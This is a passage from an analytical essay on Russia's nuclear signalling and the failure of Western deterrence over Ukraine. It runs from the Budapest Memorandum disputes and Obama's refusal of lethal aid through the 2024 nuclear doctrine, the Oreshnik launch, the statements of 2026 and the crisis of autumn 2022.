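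Russia has never admitted breaking the memorandum. At a press conference on 4 March 2014, Putin argued that if the events in Kyiv were a revolution, a new state had emerged there, as in Russia after 1917, and Russia had signed no binding agreements with it. War on the Rocks answers that international agreements bind states and outlast changes of government. At the same press conference, Putin called Yanukovych Ukraine's only legitimate president and cited his appeal for Russian troops as a legal basis for sending them. This contradicted the first argument, because if Ukraine was a new state, Yanukovych was not its president and could not invite troops in.

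On 1 April, the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2014) argued that Russia had never agreed to keep part of Ukraine inside the country against the wishes of its residents, and that 97 percent of Crimean voters had chosen Russia. But Russia had promised not to use force against Ukraine's territory, and the vote took place after Russian soldiers had taken control of Crimea. No independent observers monitored the vote, according to VOA's *Kremlin Has Flagrantly Broken Budapest Pact on Ukraine's Security*.

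In January 2016 Lavrov claimed that the Budapest Memorandum contained only one obligation, not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. Pifer replied in *Mr. Lavrov, Russia, and the Budapest Memorandum* (Brookings) by quoting its other obligations. Lavrov's ministry had acknowledged these in its 2014 statement, but dismissed them as copies of general European security principles unrelated to non-proliferation. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov nevertheless used a version of Lavrov's defence in December 2021, when about 100,000 Russian troops were near Ukraine's borders, and Lavrov did so again in October 2025, as Tyshchenko (2025) reported in *Russian foreign minister cynically claims Russia is not violating Budapest Memorandum*.

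Allison (2017) found that Russia's justifications for breaking up Ukraine lay outside international law as states had understood it in recent decades. Russia could repeat even weak justifications indefinitely because there was no arbitrator to rule on them.

### Why Obama withheld lethal arms

The Western response was mainly economic. The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions on Russia, and the International Monetary Fund lent Ukraine money. By March 2015 the United States had also provided more than $120 million in security assistance, including protective vests, night-vision goggles and radars for locating enemy artillery. Britain began training Ukrainian soldiers that year. But President Barack Obama would not send weapons.

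Obama's officials worried at first about provoking a larger war. "Nobody wants the outcome here to be a full-bore military conflict," one said in March 2014, according to National Journal's *In Ukraine as in Syria, the 'Obama Doctrine' Rules* (2014). According to a commentary by the Carnegie Endowment (2015), the White House was also quietly seeking Russian help on other issues and did not want relations to collapse entirely.

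Within four months, Blinken argued first for arming Ukraine and then against it. In November 2014 he suggested that giving Ukraine defensive lethal equipment might make the Russians "think twice", according to The Moscow Times' *Top Official Says U.S. Should Consider Giving Ukraine Lethal Aid*. In Berlin the following March he said that Russia, with its huge forces just across the border, could match any Western military support and then double, triple and quadruple it. He warned that this might lead to a cycle of escalation that neither side could control. He thought the West should confront Russia economically, where the West was stronger.

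Obama's own argument was more about each side's willingness to escalate than about geography. In an interview with the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg, excerpted in the Atlantic Council's *Obama Sees Ukraine as Putin's Client State*, he said that Ukraine would be vulnerable to Russian military domination "no matter what we do". Goldberg called this theory "escalatory dominance", the ability to outdo an opponent at each higher level of fighting. On this theory, Russia would always be willing to go further because Ukraine was a core interest for Russia and not for the United States. This is close to Schelling's point that the side with more at stake can accept more risk.

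Pifer and another former ambassador to Ukraine, John Herbst, had joined six others in early 2015 in calling for light anti-armour weapons to stop the tanks then pouring into the Donbas. Senior officials told them the White House feared that Russia would out-escalate it, or that the United States would escalate step by step until American paratroopers were in Donetsk. Their reply, in Brookings' *The Obama Doctrine and Ukraine* (2016), was that Russia could certainly escalate but might not want to, since its economy was in recession and the Kremlin was hiding its dead soldiers from the public. They also argued that Washington controlled its own steps and could tell Kyiv in advance where it would stop.

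They were right that arming Ukraine would not lead automatically to an American war with Russia. It is harder to say whether Russia would have increased its own effort in response. It had done so in August 2014, when its side was losing, which supports Blinken's argument. However, Moscow was still denying that its army was in Ukraine, and each further increase made that harder to deny. Obama's theory also left out the possibility that weapons could be useful without winning the contest. If they increased Russia's losses with each advance, Russia might settle for less.

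The Trump administration changed the policy in December 2017, and in March 2018 it cleared the sale of 210 Javelin anti-tank missiles and 37 launchers for about $47 million. Ukraine had to store them away from the front. Russia protested but did not greatly increase its forces in the Donbas in response. This is weak evidence against the prediction that Russia would answer any lethal aid with more of its own, because the front had barely moved since 2015 and the stored missiles did not threaten Russia's position. Sending them in February 2015, during a Russian-led offensive, would have been a much riskier test.

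### Nuclear signals over Crimea

Russia ordered snap exercises of its nuclear forces, including test launches of several intercontinental missiles, as it occupied Crimea in March 2014. It held another exercise during the offensive of early 2015 and flew far more bomber patrols than before. Lavikainen, a researcher at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes these moves, along with veiled threats from Lavrov and others, as an attempt to make NATO think intervention would be dangerous.

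In a documentary on the annexation of Crimea, broadcast on Russian state television in March 2015, Putin said of putting nuclear forces on alert, "We were ready to do it", according to DW's *Putin* (2015). He recalled telling foreign leaders at the time that Crimea was historically Russian and that Russia could not abandon the people there. He thought nobody had wanted to start a world war because he had been frank with them.

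Putin never ordered the nuclear alert and revealed only a year later that he had considered it, so it cannot have frightened anyone in 2014. The broadcast in which he revealed this may have been aimed at events at the time it aired. It came ten days after Blinken's speech in Berlin, while Western governments were still arguing about arms for Ukraine.

Lavikainen goes further and credits Russia's nuclear signals with deterring lethal aid in 2014 and 2015. The reasons American officials gave do not support this very well. Blinken's argument that Russia would match and quadruple Western arms would apply just as well if Russia had no nuclear weapons. The fear of ending up with American troops in Donetsk is better evidence, since a direct war between the United States and Russia could turn nuclear. Officials may also have been more worried than they admitted. But conventional military concerns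 explain most of what they said, and no Western government had seriously proposed to fight for Crimea, so there was little intervention for the signals to deter.

### The demands of December 2021

Russia began massing troops near Ukraine again in 2021. On 17 December it published two draft agreements, one for the United States and one for NATO. *Putin's Ukraine peace plan* (Averre, 2026) describes them as effectively an ultimatum.

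| Demand | Addressed to |
|---|---|
| Stop NATO's enlargement and keep Ukraine out permanently | Both |
| Set up no American bases in, and end military cooperation with, former Soviet republics outside NATO | United States |
| Bring home nuclear weapons stationed abroad | United States |
| Withdraw allied forces sent to other European countries since May 1997 | NATO |
| Conduct no military activity in Ukraine, elsewhere in Eastern Europe, the South Caucasus or Central Asia | NATO |
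| Keep land-based short- and intermediate-range missiles out of reach of the other side's territory | Both |

Only the last demand would have seriously limited Russia in return. The date in the fourth comes before any of the former communist countries of Eastern Europe joined the alliance, so Poland and the Baltic states would have remained members but lost the allied troops stationed there. Russia also wanted all of this to be legally binding, a kind of commitment the United States had refused to give Ukraine in the 1990s.

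The drafts were an act of compellence. Russia demanded changes to the military order of half a continent and implied, with the troops around Ukraine, that it would use force if refused. It addressed its demands to Ukraine's patrons, although Ukraine was the country in danger.

The United States and NATO replied in writing on 26 January 2022. They refused to close the alliance to new members or to pull forces back to their 1997 positions, but offered talks on missiles and military exercises. The United States was willing to discuss letting Russia check that American missile-defence bases in Romania and Poland held no Tomahawk cruise missiles, which could reach Russian territory. Russia answered that the West had ignored its main demands. On 19 February it held a nuclear exercise in which it launched intercontinental missiles. Russia normally holds such exercises in the autumn, and Lavikainen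 thinks it postponed the 2021 one to coincide with the invasion.

Some analysts regard the drafts as a serious opening bid, and others as a pretext for a war Russia had already decided on. Russia's lack of interest in the offer on missiles favours the second view, since missiles near its borders were one of its stated grievances. But Putin may have been willing to accept a large enough concession on Ukraine itself and uninterested in small concessions on other issues.

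### Ruling out American troops

On 8 December 2021, the day after a video call with Putin, Biden told reporters that he was not considering sending American troops to fight in Ukraine. He said the duty to defend NATO allies did not extend to Ukraine. Instead of force, he threatened severe sanctions. In February 2022 the Pentagon withdrew about 160 soldiers who had been training Ukrainian forces.

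Critics say that Biden gave up a deterrent and got nothing in return. Schelling's reasoning partly supports them. If Ukraine was worth 30 to Russia and a nuclear war would have meant a loss of 1,000 (the same invented values as before), even a 3 percent risk of nuclear war would have cancelled the gain from invading. Biden could have declined to say what he would do. If the trainers had stayed, a Russian attack would have risked killing Americans, and that risk is more convincing than any statement.

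The other reading is that Biden only admitted what was already known. The United States had not fought for Ukraine in 2014, and Obama had explained why in 2016. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, cites his remarks as evidence that American unwillingness to fight for Ukraine was already clear. If Washington had hinted at an intervention it did not intend, it might have misled Kyiv more than Moscow, and Ukraine could have planned its defence around help that would not come. Biden also had to consider Americans and allies who would support sanctions more readily if they were sure they were not being led into a war.

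The evidence better supports the second reading. Putin had probably learned more from eight years of American behaviour than from one answer to a reporter. Even so, Biden ruled out a fight that Putin could previously only consider unlikely, and he did so while the troops were still gathering and without getting a Russian concession in exchange. The effect on Putin's decision was probably small, but nobody outside the Kremlin can measure it.

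### Why deterrence failed

The simplest explanation for the invasions is that Ukraine had no binding security guarantee. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, and neither country was in NATO. Russia did not invade Estonia or Latvia, which were NATO members, although about a quarter of their people are ethnic Russians. Membership did not prevent every hostile act, as Pifer and Herbst mention that Russia kidnapped an Estonian counterintelligence officer on the last day of a NATO summit. The explanation fits the pattern of invasions well but leaves out motive. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, also stayed outside NATO until 2023, and Russia did not invade it. The lack of a guarantee made Ukraine easier to attack but did not give Russia a reason to attack it.

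Others blame the weak response to Crimea. In Foreign Policy's *The Long, Destructive Shadow of Obama's Russia Doctrine*, Adrian Karatnycky argues that Obama's remarks in a 2016 interview signalled to Putin that the United States would stand down if he widened the war. Obama had rejected this kind of argument in that interview, pointing out that Putin invaded Georgia under George W. Bush, whom nobody considered too cautious about using force, and while more than 100,000 American troops were in Iraq. The example is weaker than he made it sound, because troops committed to Iraq were hardly available for Georgia.

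The sanctions of 2014 damaged Russia's economy. Blinken listed $151 billion in capital flight over a year, inflation of 15 percent and $100 billion in reserves spent on defending the rouble. But the price of oil had halved in the same period, so sanctions caused only part of the damage, and Russia kept the territory it had seized. In 2015, the year after the annexation, European companies agreed with Gazprom to build Nord Stream 2, a second gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. Given this history, a Russian leader in 2021 could reasonably have expected Western anger to fade. That would help explain why Biden's threat of much harsher sanctions failed, though Putin may have believed the threat and decided that Ukraine was worth the sanctions.

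A third explanation is that Russia attacked because it feared NATO. The alliance had declared in 2008 that Ukraine and Georgia would one day become members, and an end to enlargement was Russia's main demand in the agreements it drafted in December 2021. In his speech on annexing Crimea, Putin said NATO's navy could have ended up in Sevastopol, the base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Even Blinken said in 2015 that he understood how Russians could see enlargement as an attempt to encircle them.

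The timing is a problem for the view that Russia invaded out of fear of NATO. When Russia seized Crimea, Ukrainian law committed the country to staying out of military alliances, and parliament dropped that policy only in December 2014, after the invasion. In 2021 Ukraine still had no date for joining NATO, and several members opposed its membership. Finland joined in 2023, more than doubling NATO's land border with Russia, and Russia did not respond with force. Putin had also written in July 2021 that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, an idea that would make an independent, Western-leaning Ukraine intolerable even if it never joined an alliance. Obama thought that in 2014 Putin was trying to keep control of a client state he was losing. Russia could easily have both feared NATO and wanted to control Ukraine, but the wish for control explains the seizure of Crimea better.

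The invasion of 2022 would not have taken the form it did if Putin had not also misjudged Ukraine. In March 2014 he said he was certain that Russian and Ukrainian soldiers would never face each other and would be "on the same side in a fight". Taking Crimea almost without a shot must have encouraged this belief, though the fighting in the Donbas should have corrected it. Blinken observed that by 2015 Ukraine was more united and more Western-oriented than ever, and that its people's anger at Russia would take a long time to overcome. Yet in February 2022 Russia sent fewer than 200,000 troops to subdue a country of about 40 million, with columns heading straight for the capital. Two days into the invasion, the state news agency RIA Novosti published an article celebrating victory, apparently by mistake. American officials had also thought that Kyiv might fall within days.

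This error was probably the main reason deterrence failed in 2022. Sanctions take months or years to work and seem less frightening to a government that expects to win in a week. Western weapons could have deterred Russia by making success look unlikely, but only if Putin believed that Ukrainians would use them. Lavikainen thinks the nuclear signals around the invasion rested on the same expectation of a quick victory. Russia probably meant them to paralyse Western support for the short time it expected to need to take Kyiv.

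## Russia's nuclear signals from 2022 to 2026

Russia probably meant its nuclear warnings of February 2022 for a short war, but it has kept issuing them for almost five years. They range from remarks at press conferences to the launch of a new type of missile, and they differ most in how much risk they carry for Russia. A speech carries almost none, so a government that would never use nuclear weapons can make the same threats as one that would. Bringing warheads out of storage is riskier because it makes accidents more likely and prompts the other side to prepare. Foreign governments can learn more from a step like that than from a speech, but most of Russia's signals have carried little risk.

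### From speeches to deployments

In *Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine* (2025), Dimitri Minic, a historian at the French Institute of International Relations, dates Putin's own nuclear statements up to June 2024 and matches them with the events that prompted them. *The Long Shadow*, a 2024 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, also covers military and diplomatic steps. The demands in the table are partly inferred, because Russia often left them vague.

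| Date | Signal | Apparent demand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2022 | Putin's speech on the invasion | NATO should stay out | CSIS |
| 27 February 2022 | Putin puts nuclear forces on alert | Western governments should drop sanctions and "aggressive statements" | CSIS |
| Late April 2022 | Putin promises a lightning response to interference | The West should stay out during the new Donbas offensive | Minic |
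| 21 September 2022 | Putin's speech on mobilisation | Ukraine and the West should leave territory claimed by Russia alone | Minic |
| 2 February 2023 | Putin's speech on the anniversary of Stalingrad | Germany should not supply tanks | Minic |
| 21 February 2023 | Russia suspends its part in the New START treaty | The United States should stop backing Ukraine | CSIS |
| 25 March 2023 | Putin announces nuclear weapons for Belarus | No specific demand; a warning to NATO | CSIS |
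| 13 July 2023 | Lavrov calls F-16 jets for Ukraine a nuclear threat | The West should withhold them | Minic |
| 29 February and 13 March 2024 | Putin's speech to parliament and a television interview | France and others should not send ground troops | Minic |
| 5, 7 and 20 June 2024 | Putin's remarks, including hints of a new nuclear doctrine | The United States should stop letting Ukraine strike inside Russia with American weapons | Minic |

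Some of these warnings came too late to deter anything. Germany had agreed to send Leopard tanks a week before Putin spoke about them, and Biden had already allowed strikes across the border when Putin raised the doctrine. Russia was asking governments to reverse decisions they had already announced, which Schelling would have expected to be harder than preventing those decisions.

On 27 February 2022, Putin told his defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, to place the deterrence forces on what CSIS translates as "high combat alert". The next day Shoigu reported that the command posts of the strategic nuclear forces had more staff on duty. American officials did not fully understand the order and saw no "muscle movements" in the forces themselves. When a reporter asked Biden whether Americans should worry about nuclear war, he said no. The Pentagon nevertheless postponed and later cancelled a test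 of its Minuteman III intercontinental missile to avoid any misunderstanding. Russia did not reciprocate, and on 20 April it tested its new Sarmat missile.

Putin had justified the alert partly by citing Western sanctions, but Minic points out that Russian doctrine had never treated economic measures as grounds for nuclear deterrence. A nuclear threat was so disproportionate a response to sanctions that it was hard to believe, and Western governments kept the sanctions in place.

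Exercises take more effort than statements, but Russia holds large nuclear exercises in most years, so they send a message mainly through their timing. One came just before the invasion and another in October 2022, when Russia was losing ground. The joint exercise with Belarus in June 2024 was different because the two countries practised using tactical nuclear weapons, which would be far more relevant to a war in Ukraine than intercontinental missiles.

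Stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus took Russia more than a year. On 27 February 2022 Belarus held a referendum on a new constitution that dropped the country's non-nuclear status. In June Putin promised its president, Alexander Lukashenko, missiles and aircraft able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and in March 2023 he announced that Russian warheads would follow. He argued that the United States had long done the same by keeping nuclear bombs in allied countries and training allied crews. The comparison put NATO governments on the defensive about their own arrangements. This step committed Russia more than any other before November 2024, because withdrawing weapons from an ally is awkward. But Moscow kept command of the weapons, and Western governments criticised the move without changing much in response.

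Russia also withdrew from arms control in stages. In August 2022 it alone blocked agreement among 191 states at a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, and in November 2023 it revoked its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests. Putin openly tied the New START decision to Ukraine, ridiculing the idea that there was "no connection" between strategic weapons and the war. These steps removed reassurance but did not themselves add warheads, and Russia said it would keep to New START's numerical limits.

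### When the signals peaked

CSIS researchers collected almost 450 items from the first year and a half of the war, including officials' remarks, policy decisions and military moves. They divided the items into three periods and compared the changes in tone with events at the front and abroad.

From February to July 2022, Russia mostly warned NATO against joining the war. The signals then peaked in September and October, while Ukrainian forces were advancing in the Kharkiv and Kherson regions. From November 2022 to July 2023, Russian officials made less urgent threats over many more issues, including depleted uranium ammunition, F-16s and attacks on Crimea. They reacted mildly when Ukraine struck deep inside Russia. CSIS concludes that Moscow raised its nuclear rhetoric when it faced setbacks, and expects Moscow to do so again.

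Outside pressure also seems to have helped soften Russia's nuclear rhetoric, which eased in late October and November 2022 after warnings from the United States and its allies and from India and China. But the CSIS study covers only one major peak in the rhetoric, and several possible causes of its decline came close together. CSIS does not try to determine which was decisive.

In August 2022, while the treaty conference was in session, Russian officials repeated that nobody could win a nuclear war and denied having threatened one. They dropped this line soon after the conference failed. They seem to have been adjusting their message to their audience, and CSIS also finds that Russian officials sound milder when they speak to non-Western media. However, Ukraine's counter-offensives began around the time the officials dropped the line, which could also explain the change.

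Minic's dates suggest that the pattern changed after 2022. That year, Putin's threats came with the invasion and with trouble at the front. In 2023 and 2024, nearly all of them responded to something a Western government had done or proposed, such as President Emmanuel Macron's refusal in February 2024 to rule out sending French troops. By then the front was fairly stable, and Russia had more to fear from new Western decisions than from a sudden collapse.

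### Steps that Russia did not take

Russian military writers have long described steps that would make a nuclear threat convincing. Minic lists a nuclear test, moving warheads from central depots to bases, issuing them to combat units, putting tactical weapons on ships and submarines, and fielding short-range nuclear weapons for the artillery. By October 2025 he found that Russia had taken none of these steps in earnest. The deployment in Belarus came closest but fell well short of arming units for a strike.

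According to the estimate CSIS uses, Russia had about 4,489 warheads for its forces in 2023. Of these, 1,674 were deployed strategic warheads, meaning they were mounted on missiles or otherwise ready for immediate use. Russia could order them to a higher alert without moving anything, which helps explain why American officials saw so little in February 2022. The other warheads were in storage, including about 1,816 tactical warheads for shorter-range weapons. A limited strike in or near Ukraine would most likely use a tactical warhead, which crews would first have to take out of its depot, transport under guard and fit to a missile or aircraft.

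Western intelligence agencies watch Russia's nuclear depots, and nobody has publicly reported preparations to use the weapons. Russia might have hidden a small movement, but a hidden movement would have been useless as a signal. Minic argues that Russia held back because such steps would have indicated an intention to use nuclear weapons, which he is sure Moscow never had. Putin may instead have wanted to keep the choice open and thought preparations too dangerous. Either way, foreign governments could see that Russia's threats had grown much faster than its preparations. Each time one of Ukraine's backers crossed a Russian red line and nothing happened, the next warning was easier to discount.

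### The Russian argument over worn-out threats

Russians noticed this too. Minic heads his account of the military's criticism "the red lines reddened with shame", and nationalist commentators mocked the government for drawing lines it did not defend.

Russian theorists had warned that a head of state should be involved in nuclear threats only indirectly, and should never phrase a threat in a way that made it difficult not to carry out. Putin did much of the threatening himself. He also kept contradicting himself, as in December 2022, when he assured his audience that Russia had not "lost all reason". These reversals may have been deliberate, since uncertainty leaves him more freedom, but they also made each warning sound less final.

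In a June 2023 article, Sergei Karaganov, a well-known Russian foreign-policy expert, called for a preventive nuclear strike on Western Europe to win the war. Putin publicly rejected the idea within days and again in October, but in May 2024 he commissioned Karaganov to study nuclear deterrence. Karaganov boasted that his article had led Western leaders to start calling for restraint. That is hard to believe, because they had been worrying about escalation since the first day of the war.

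The officers who develop nuclear policy were more discreet. Senior figures in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the defence ministry's research institutes argued that nuclear weapons would have to be central to Russian deterrence for the next two to three decades, because the war had worn down the army and sanctions were slowing its modernisation. The Rocket Forces had a stake in this advice, since such a policy would bring them money and status, but its premise was sound because Russia's conventional forces had fared badly.

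Russian theorists had imagined a limited nuclear strike as a single demonstration that would shock an enemy into stopping. But Minic cites an average interception rate of around 83 percent for Russian missiles fired at Ukraine, including types that can carry nuclear warheads. If that average held for every missile, Russia would have to launch 13 to have a 90 percent chance of getting at least one through, and two or three might arrive. The real odds vary a great deal by type, and ballistic missiles are harder to stop. Still, a strike that requires a salvo would hardly be limited. Minic thinks this could push Moscow towards missiles that are harder to intercept, larger nuclear strikes, or reliance on its intercontinental forces.

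### The doctrine of November 2024

Russia responded formally with a new nuclear doctrine, which Putin outlined to his Security Council on 25 September 2024. According to *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* (Liang and Mutalov, 2024), officials from several ministries had worked on it for a year. Putin signed it on 19 November, within days of Biden's decision to let Ukraine fire longer-range American missiles into Russia. Work on the doctrine therefore began well before Biden's decision, though Putin could choose when to publish it.

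In the Russian Foreign Ministry's official English version of *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), three provisions bear most directly on Ukraine.

Under clause 11 of Russia's nuclear doctrine, Russia will regard an attack by a non-nuclear state "with the participation or support of a nuclear state" as a joint attack. This clearly describes Ukraine and its American, British and French backers. The clause resembles the exception in paragraph 5 of the Budapest Memorandum for attacks made in association with a nuclear power, but "support" is a much looser term. The doctrine doesn't define it, so it might mean troops, or only shells and satellite images. Clause 11 is in the part of the doctrine on the nature of deterrence, not among the conditions for nuclear use, so a joint attack would permit a nuclear strike only if one of those conditions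 also applied.

**Territorial integrity (clauses 18 and 19d).** Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. In the 2020 version, a conventional attack had to threaten "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The new threshold is lower on paper, because a country can lose a province and survive. Russia also claims Crimea and four other Ukrainian regions as its own, including areas its army has never held, so the clause, read literally, could cover a Ukrainian advance inside Ukraine. Yet Ukrainian troops were occupying part of Russia's Kursk region when Putin signed the doctrine, and he evidently did not consider that threat critical.

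**Mass air attack (clause 19e).** The 2020 list included the launch of ballistic missiles against Russia. The new one adds reliable data on a "massive" launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons, once they cross the Russian border. Russia would not have to wait for them to hit anything or know whether they carried nuclear warheads. The clause does not specify how many would count as "massive".

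Other changes widen the range of possible targets. Under clause 10, aggression by one member of an alliance counts as aggression by the whole alliance. Oleg Krivolapov, a specialist on the United States at the Russian Academy of Sciences, takes this as a warning against a single NATO country sending troops on its own initiative. He was one of six Russian experts who commented on the doctrine soon after its publication, and they disagree about how much it changed. Dmitri Trenin, a prominent strategist, writes that the West had lost its fear of nuclear weapons and that the changes were meant to restore that fear. Prokhor Tebin, who directs a centre for military-economic studies, does not consider the changes revolutionary and calls the lower threshold restrained and responsible.

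The wording fits Trenin's account of the purpose. Russia "reserves the right" to act, the listed conditions only "enable the possibility" of nuclear use, and the president alone decides. Clause 16 makes uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use a principle of deterrence. Putin remained entirely free to back out, which by Schelling's logic weakens the threat. In Krivolapov's milder reading, a detailed list also reassures opponents that Russia will not use nuclear weapons in other circumstances. But the list can reassure them only if they can tell what it covers, and the most important terms are undefined.

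The doctrine may still matter beyond this war. Minic thinks it mainly serves Russia's ambitions in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, where a weakened Russian army might one day face NATO. A doctrine written to frighten can also shape what officers plan and train for, making nuclear use easier to order later.

### The Oreshnik launch

Two days after signing the doctrine, Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, but this one did not. The missile can reach most of Europe but not the United States, and it releases several warheads that fall at very high speed. Its mobile launcher makes it hard to find before launch. A 1987 treaty banned American and Russian land-based missiles of this range until it lapsed in 2019.

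Putin presented the launch as an answer to Ukraine's first strikes on Russia with American and British long-range missiles. It did modest damage in Dnipro for such an expensive weapon, and Russia had cheaper ways to hit the city. The main audience was in Europe, where governments had just seen Russia demonstrate a missile that could carry nuclear warheads to their capitals and that few defences could stop. The launch also addressed the officers' worry about interception.

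The missile launch probably did more than any other signal to make Russia's warnings believable, because Russia had finally acted after issuing one. Pyotr Topychkanov, an arms-control specialist, observed in Krivolapov et al. that more people urged attention to Moscow's signals after the launch than after the release of the doctrine alone. Russia notified the United States shortly beforehand through a channel meant to prevent nuclear accidents, so that nobody would mistake the missile for the start of a nuclear attack. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that Russia was taking little risk of accidental escalation. The launch demonstrated Russia's ability to deliver a nuclear weapon, which nobody had doubted, but revealed little about its willingness to use one.

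### The signals of autumn 2026

In late September 2026, Russian embassies claimed that NATO was preparing to blockade Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic Sea between Poland and Lithuania. The embassy in Ireland said Russia would be ready to use its whole arsenal, including nuclear weapons, if NATO countries tried to isolate the region. NATO denied any such plan and told Moscow to stop making nuclear threats.

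Putin backed the warning on 1 October at the Valdai forum, an annual meeting with foreign-policy experts. ABC News' *Putin warns of using 'all weapons' in its arsenal* (2026) reports him saying that a direct attack on Kaliningrad "or maybe some other territories" would immediately raise the question of using every available weapon. He did not specify nuclear weapons. The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment* (2026) reports that in the same speech he warned that rounds of retaliation could lead to "a fatal point of no return" and said that weapons of mass destruction must never be used.

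The embassies' message went further than Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, which describes cutting off part of Russia as a danger that might grow into a threat, but not as a condition for nuclear use. Putin called the message correct, but he himself spoke of a direct attack, which is closer to the doctrine. Both statements were ordinary deterrence aimed at NATO and contained no demands on Ukraine.

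On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and issued a four-point statement, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the same sentence in 1985. Croucher adds that Trump and Putin both raised Ukraine at the meeting but left it out of the text. Russia had endorsed the sentence in 2022 and resumed its threats afterwards. The sentence does not rule out threats, or a first strike by a leader who thinks he can keep the war limited.

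The meeting does not fit the pattern of 2022 well. AsiaOne's *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (2026) reports that a key bridge between Crimea and Russia had just been crippled. Despite this setback, Putin signed a soothing statement. But a damaged bridge is a much smaller loss than a collapsing front, and he had much to gain from appearing beside Trump and Xi.

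Four days later Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of the Security Council, published an article on nuclear weapons in a Moscow law journal. Sanders (2026), in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, reported it as a claim that Ukraine and NATO had already passed the threshold for a strike. His wording in Open Magazine's *Medvedev Says Ukraine, NATO Actions Have Prompted Russia to Consider Nuclear Strikes* (2026) is more guarded. Medvedev wrote that "formally, in a number of cases" Russia's opponents had created situations in which Russia considers the possibility of a nuclear strike. He added that the president always weighs the damage done to Russia against the response.

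In the Russian daily Kommersant's article *Медведев назвал условие использования ядерного оружия Россией* (2026), Medvedev allows for a pre-emptive strike if Western countries give Ukraine nuclear weapons, openly or in secret. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already forbids the United States, Britain and France from doing so, so meeting this demand would require nothing new of them. He also argues that when the doctrine's conditions apply, the president is "not only entitled but obliged" to use nuclear weapons. If foreign governments believed this, the threat would be much stronger, because Putin would have no choice. But the doctrine imposes no such duty, and Medvedev's own remark about weighing the damage implies that the president can still choose.

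Medvedev has little direct power and a long record of nuclear threats, so his article is weak evidence of what Putin intends. The article's more interesting point is his concession that Russia had not needed nuclear weapons in Ukraine and so had never decided to use them. Vedomosti's *Медведев* (2026) put this in its headline. On the same day, Vedomosti also reported a Russian count of 819 Ukrainian drones shot down in 24 hours. If most of them had crossed the border, they would seem to count as a massive launch under clause 19e.

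## The crisis of autumn 2022

Russia probably came closest to using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine in October 2022. Its army had just collapsed in the north-east, and Ukraine was threatening to trap a large Russian force in the south. American intelligence agencies warned that the chance of nuclear use might reach 50 percent or more if the southern lines broke. The Russians escaped across a river in November, so the estimate was never tested.

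### Kharkiv, Kherson and the speech of 21 September

In early September Ukrainian troops broke through thin Russian lines in the Kharkiv region and recaptured 12,000 square kilometres, according to Euromaidan Press' *Former spy boss* (2025). In the south they were advancing more slowly on Kherson, the only regional capital Russia had captured since the invasion. About 30,000 Russian soldiers there had the wide Dnipro river at their backs, and Ukraine had damaged the bridges with American rockets.

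Putin called up 300,000 reservists on 21 September. He also backed referendums on joining Russia, which the occupation authorities in four partly occupied regions had announced the day before, according to RFE/RL. On 30 September he declared all four regions, including Kherson, part of Russia.

Putin gave the nuclear warning in his speech on mobilisation, *Address of the President of the Russian Federation* (2022). He accused leading NATO countries of "nuclear blackmail" and claimed that some of their senior officials had spoken of using nuclear weapons against Russia. He said that Russia would use all the means at its disposal if anyone threatened its territorial integrity, and added, "It's not a bluff." He did not say whether this would cover the four regions. Later that month Lavrov said that Russia's doctrines applied to all its territory, including any that might be added to its constitution.

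Freedman (2022), in *Is Putin going to start a nuclear war?*, interpreted the nuclear threat as a deterrent from a leader under pressure. *Vladimir Putin's Speech*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that Putin was narrowing his aims and might accept the four regions as a win. On that reading, he wanted to frighten others away from land he already claimed.

The mobilisation itself was mildly reassuring. Talmadge (2022), in *Why Russia's mobilization may lower the risk of nuclear war — for now*, argued that a truly desperate Putin might have turned to tactical nuclear weapons instead. Calling up reservists makes most sense for a leader who expects to keep fighting with conventional weapons. But most of the reservists needed weeks or months of preparation, and the front at Kherson might have broken before they arrived.

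### What the 50 percent depended on

The main accounts of the American intelligence appeared in 2024. *Biden's Armageddon Moment* (Sanger, 2024) describes intercepted conversations in the Russian military about using nuclear weapons. Some were only chatter, but others involved units that would move or deploy the weapons. In the most alarming conversation, one of Russia's most senior commanders discussed the logistics of setting off a nuclear weapon on the battlefield.

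Accounts differ on how high up these discussions went. Sciutto's *US prepared 'rigorously' for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine* cites an official who said that "lower levels of the Russian system" were discussing a strike. According to AP, the journalist Bob Woodward writes that the conversations took place inside the Kremlin and that Putin was seriously considering nuclear use. But a November 2022 New York Times report, cited by CSIS, said that Putin had not taken part in the military's talks. His involvement matters because only he could order a nuclear strike, whereas officers may discuss how to use a weapon as part of their job.

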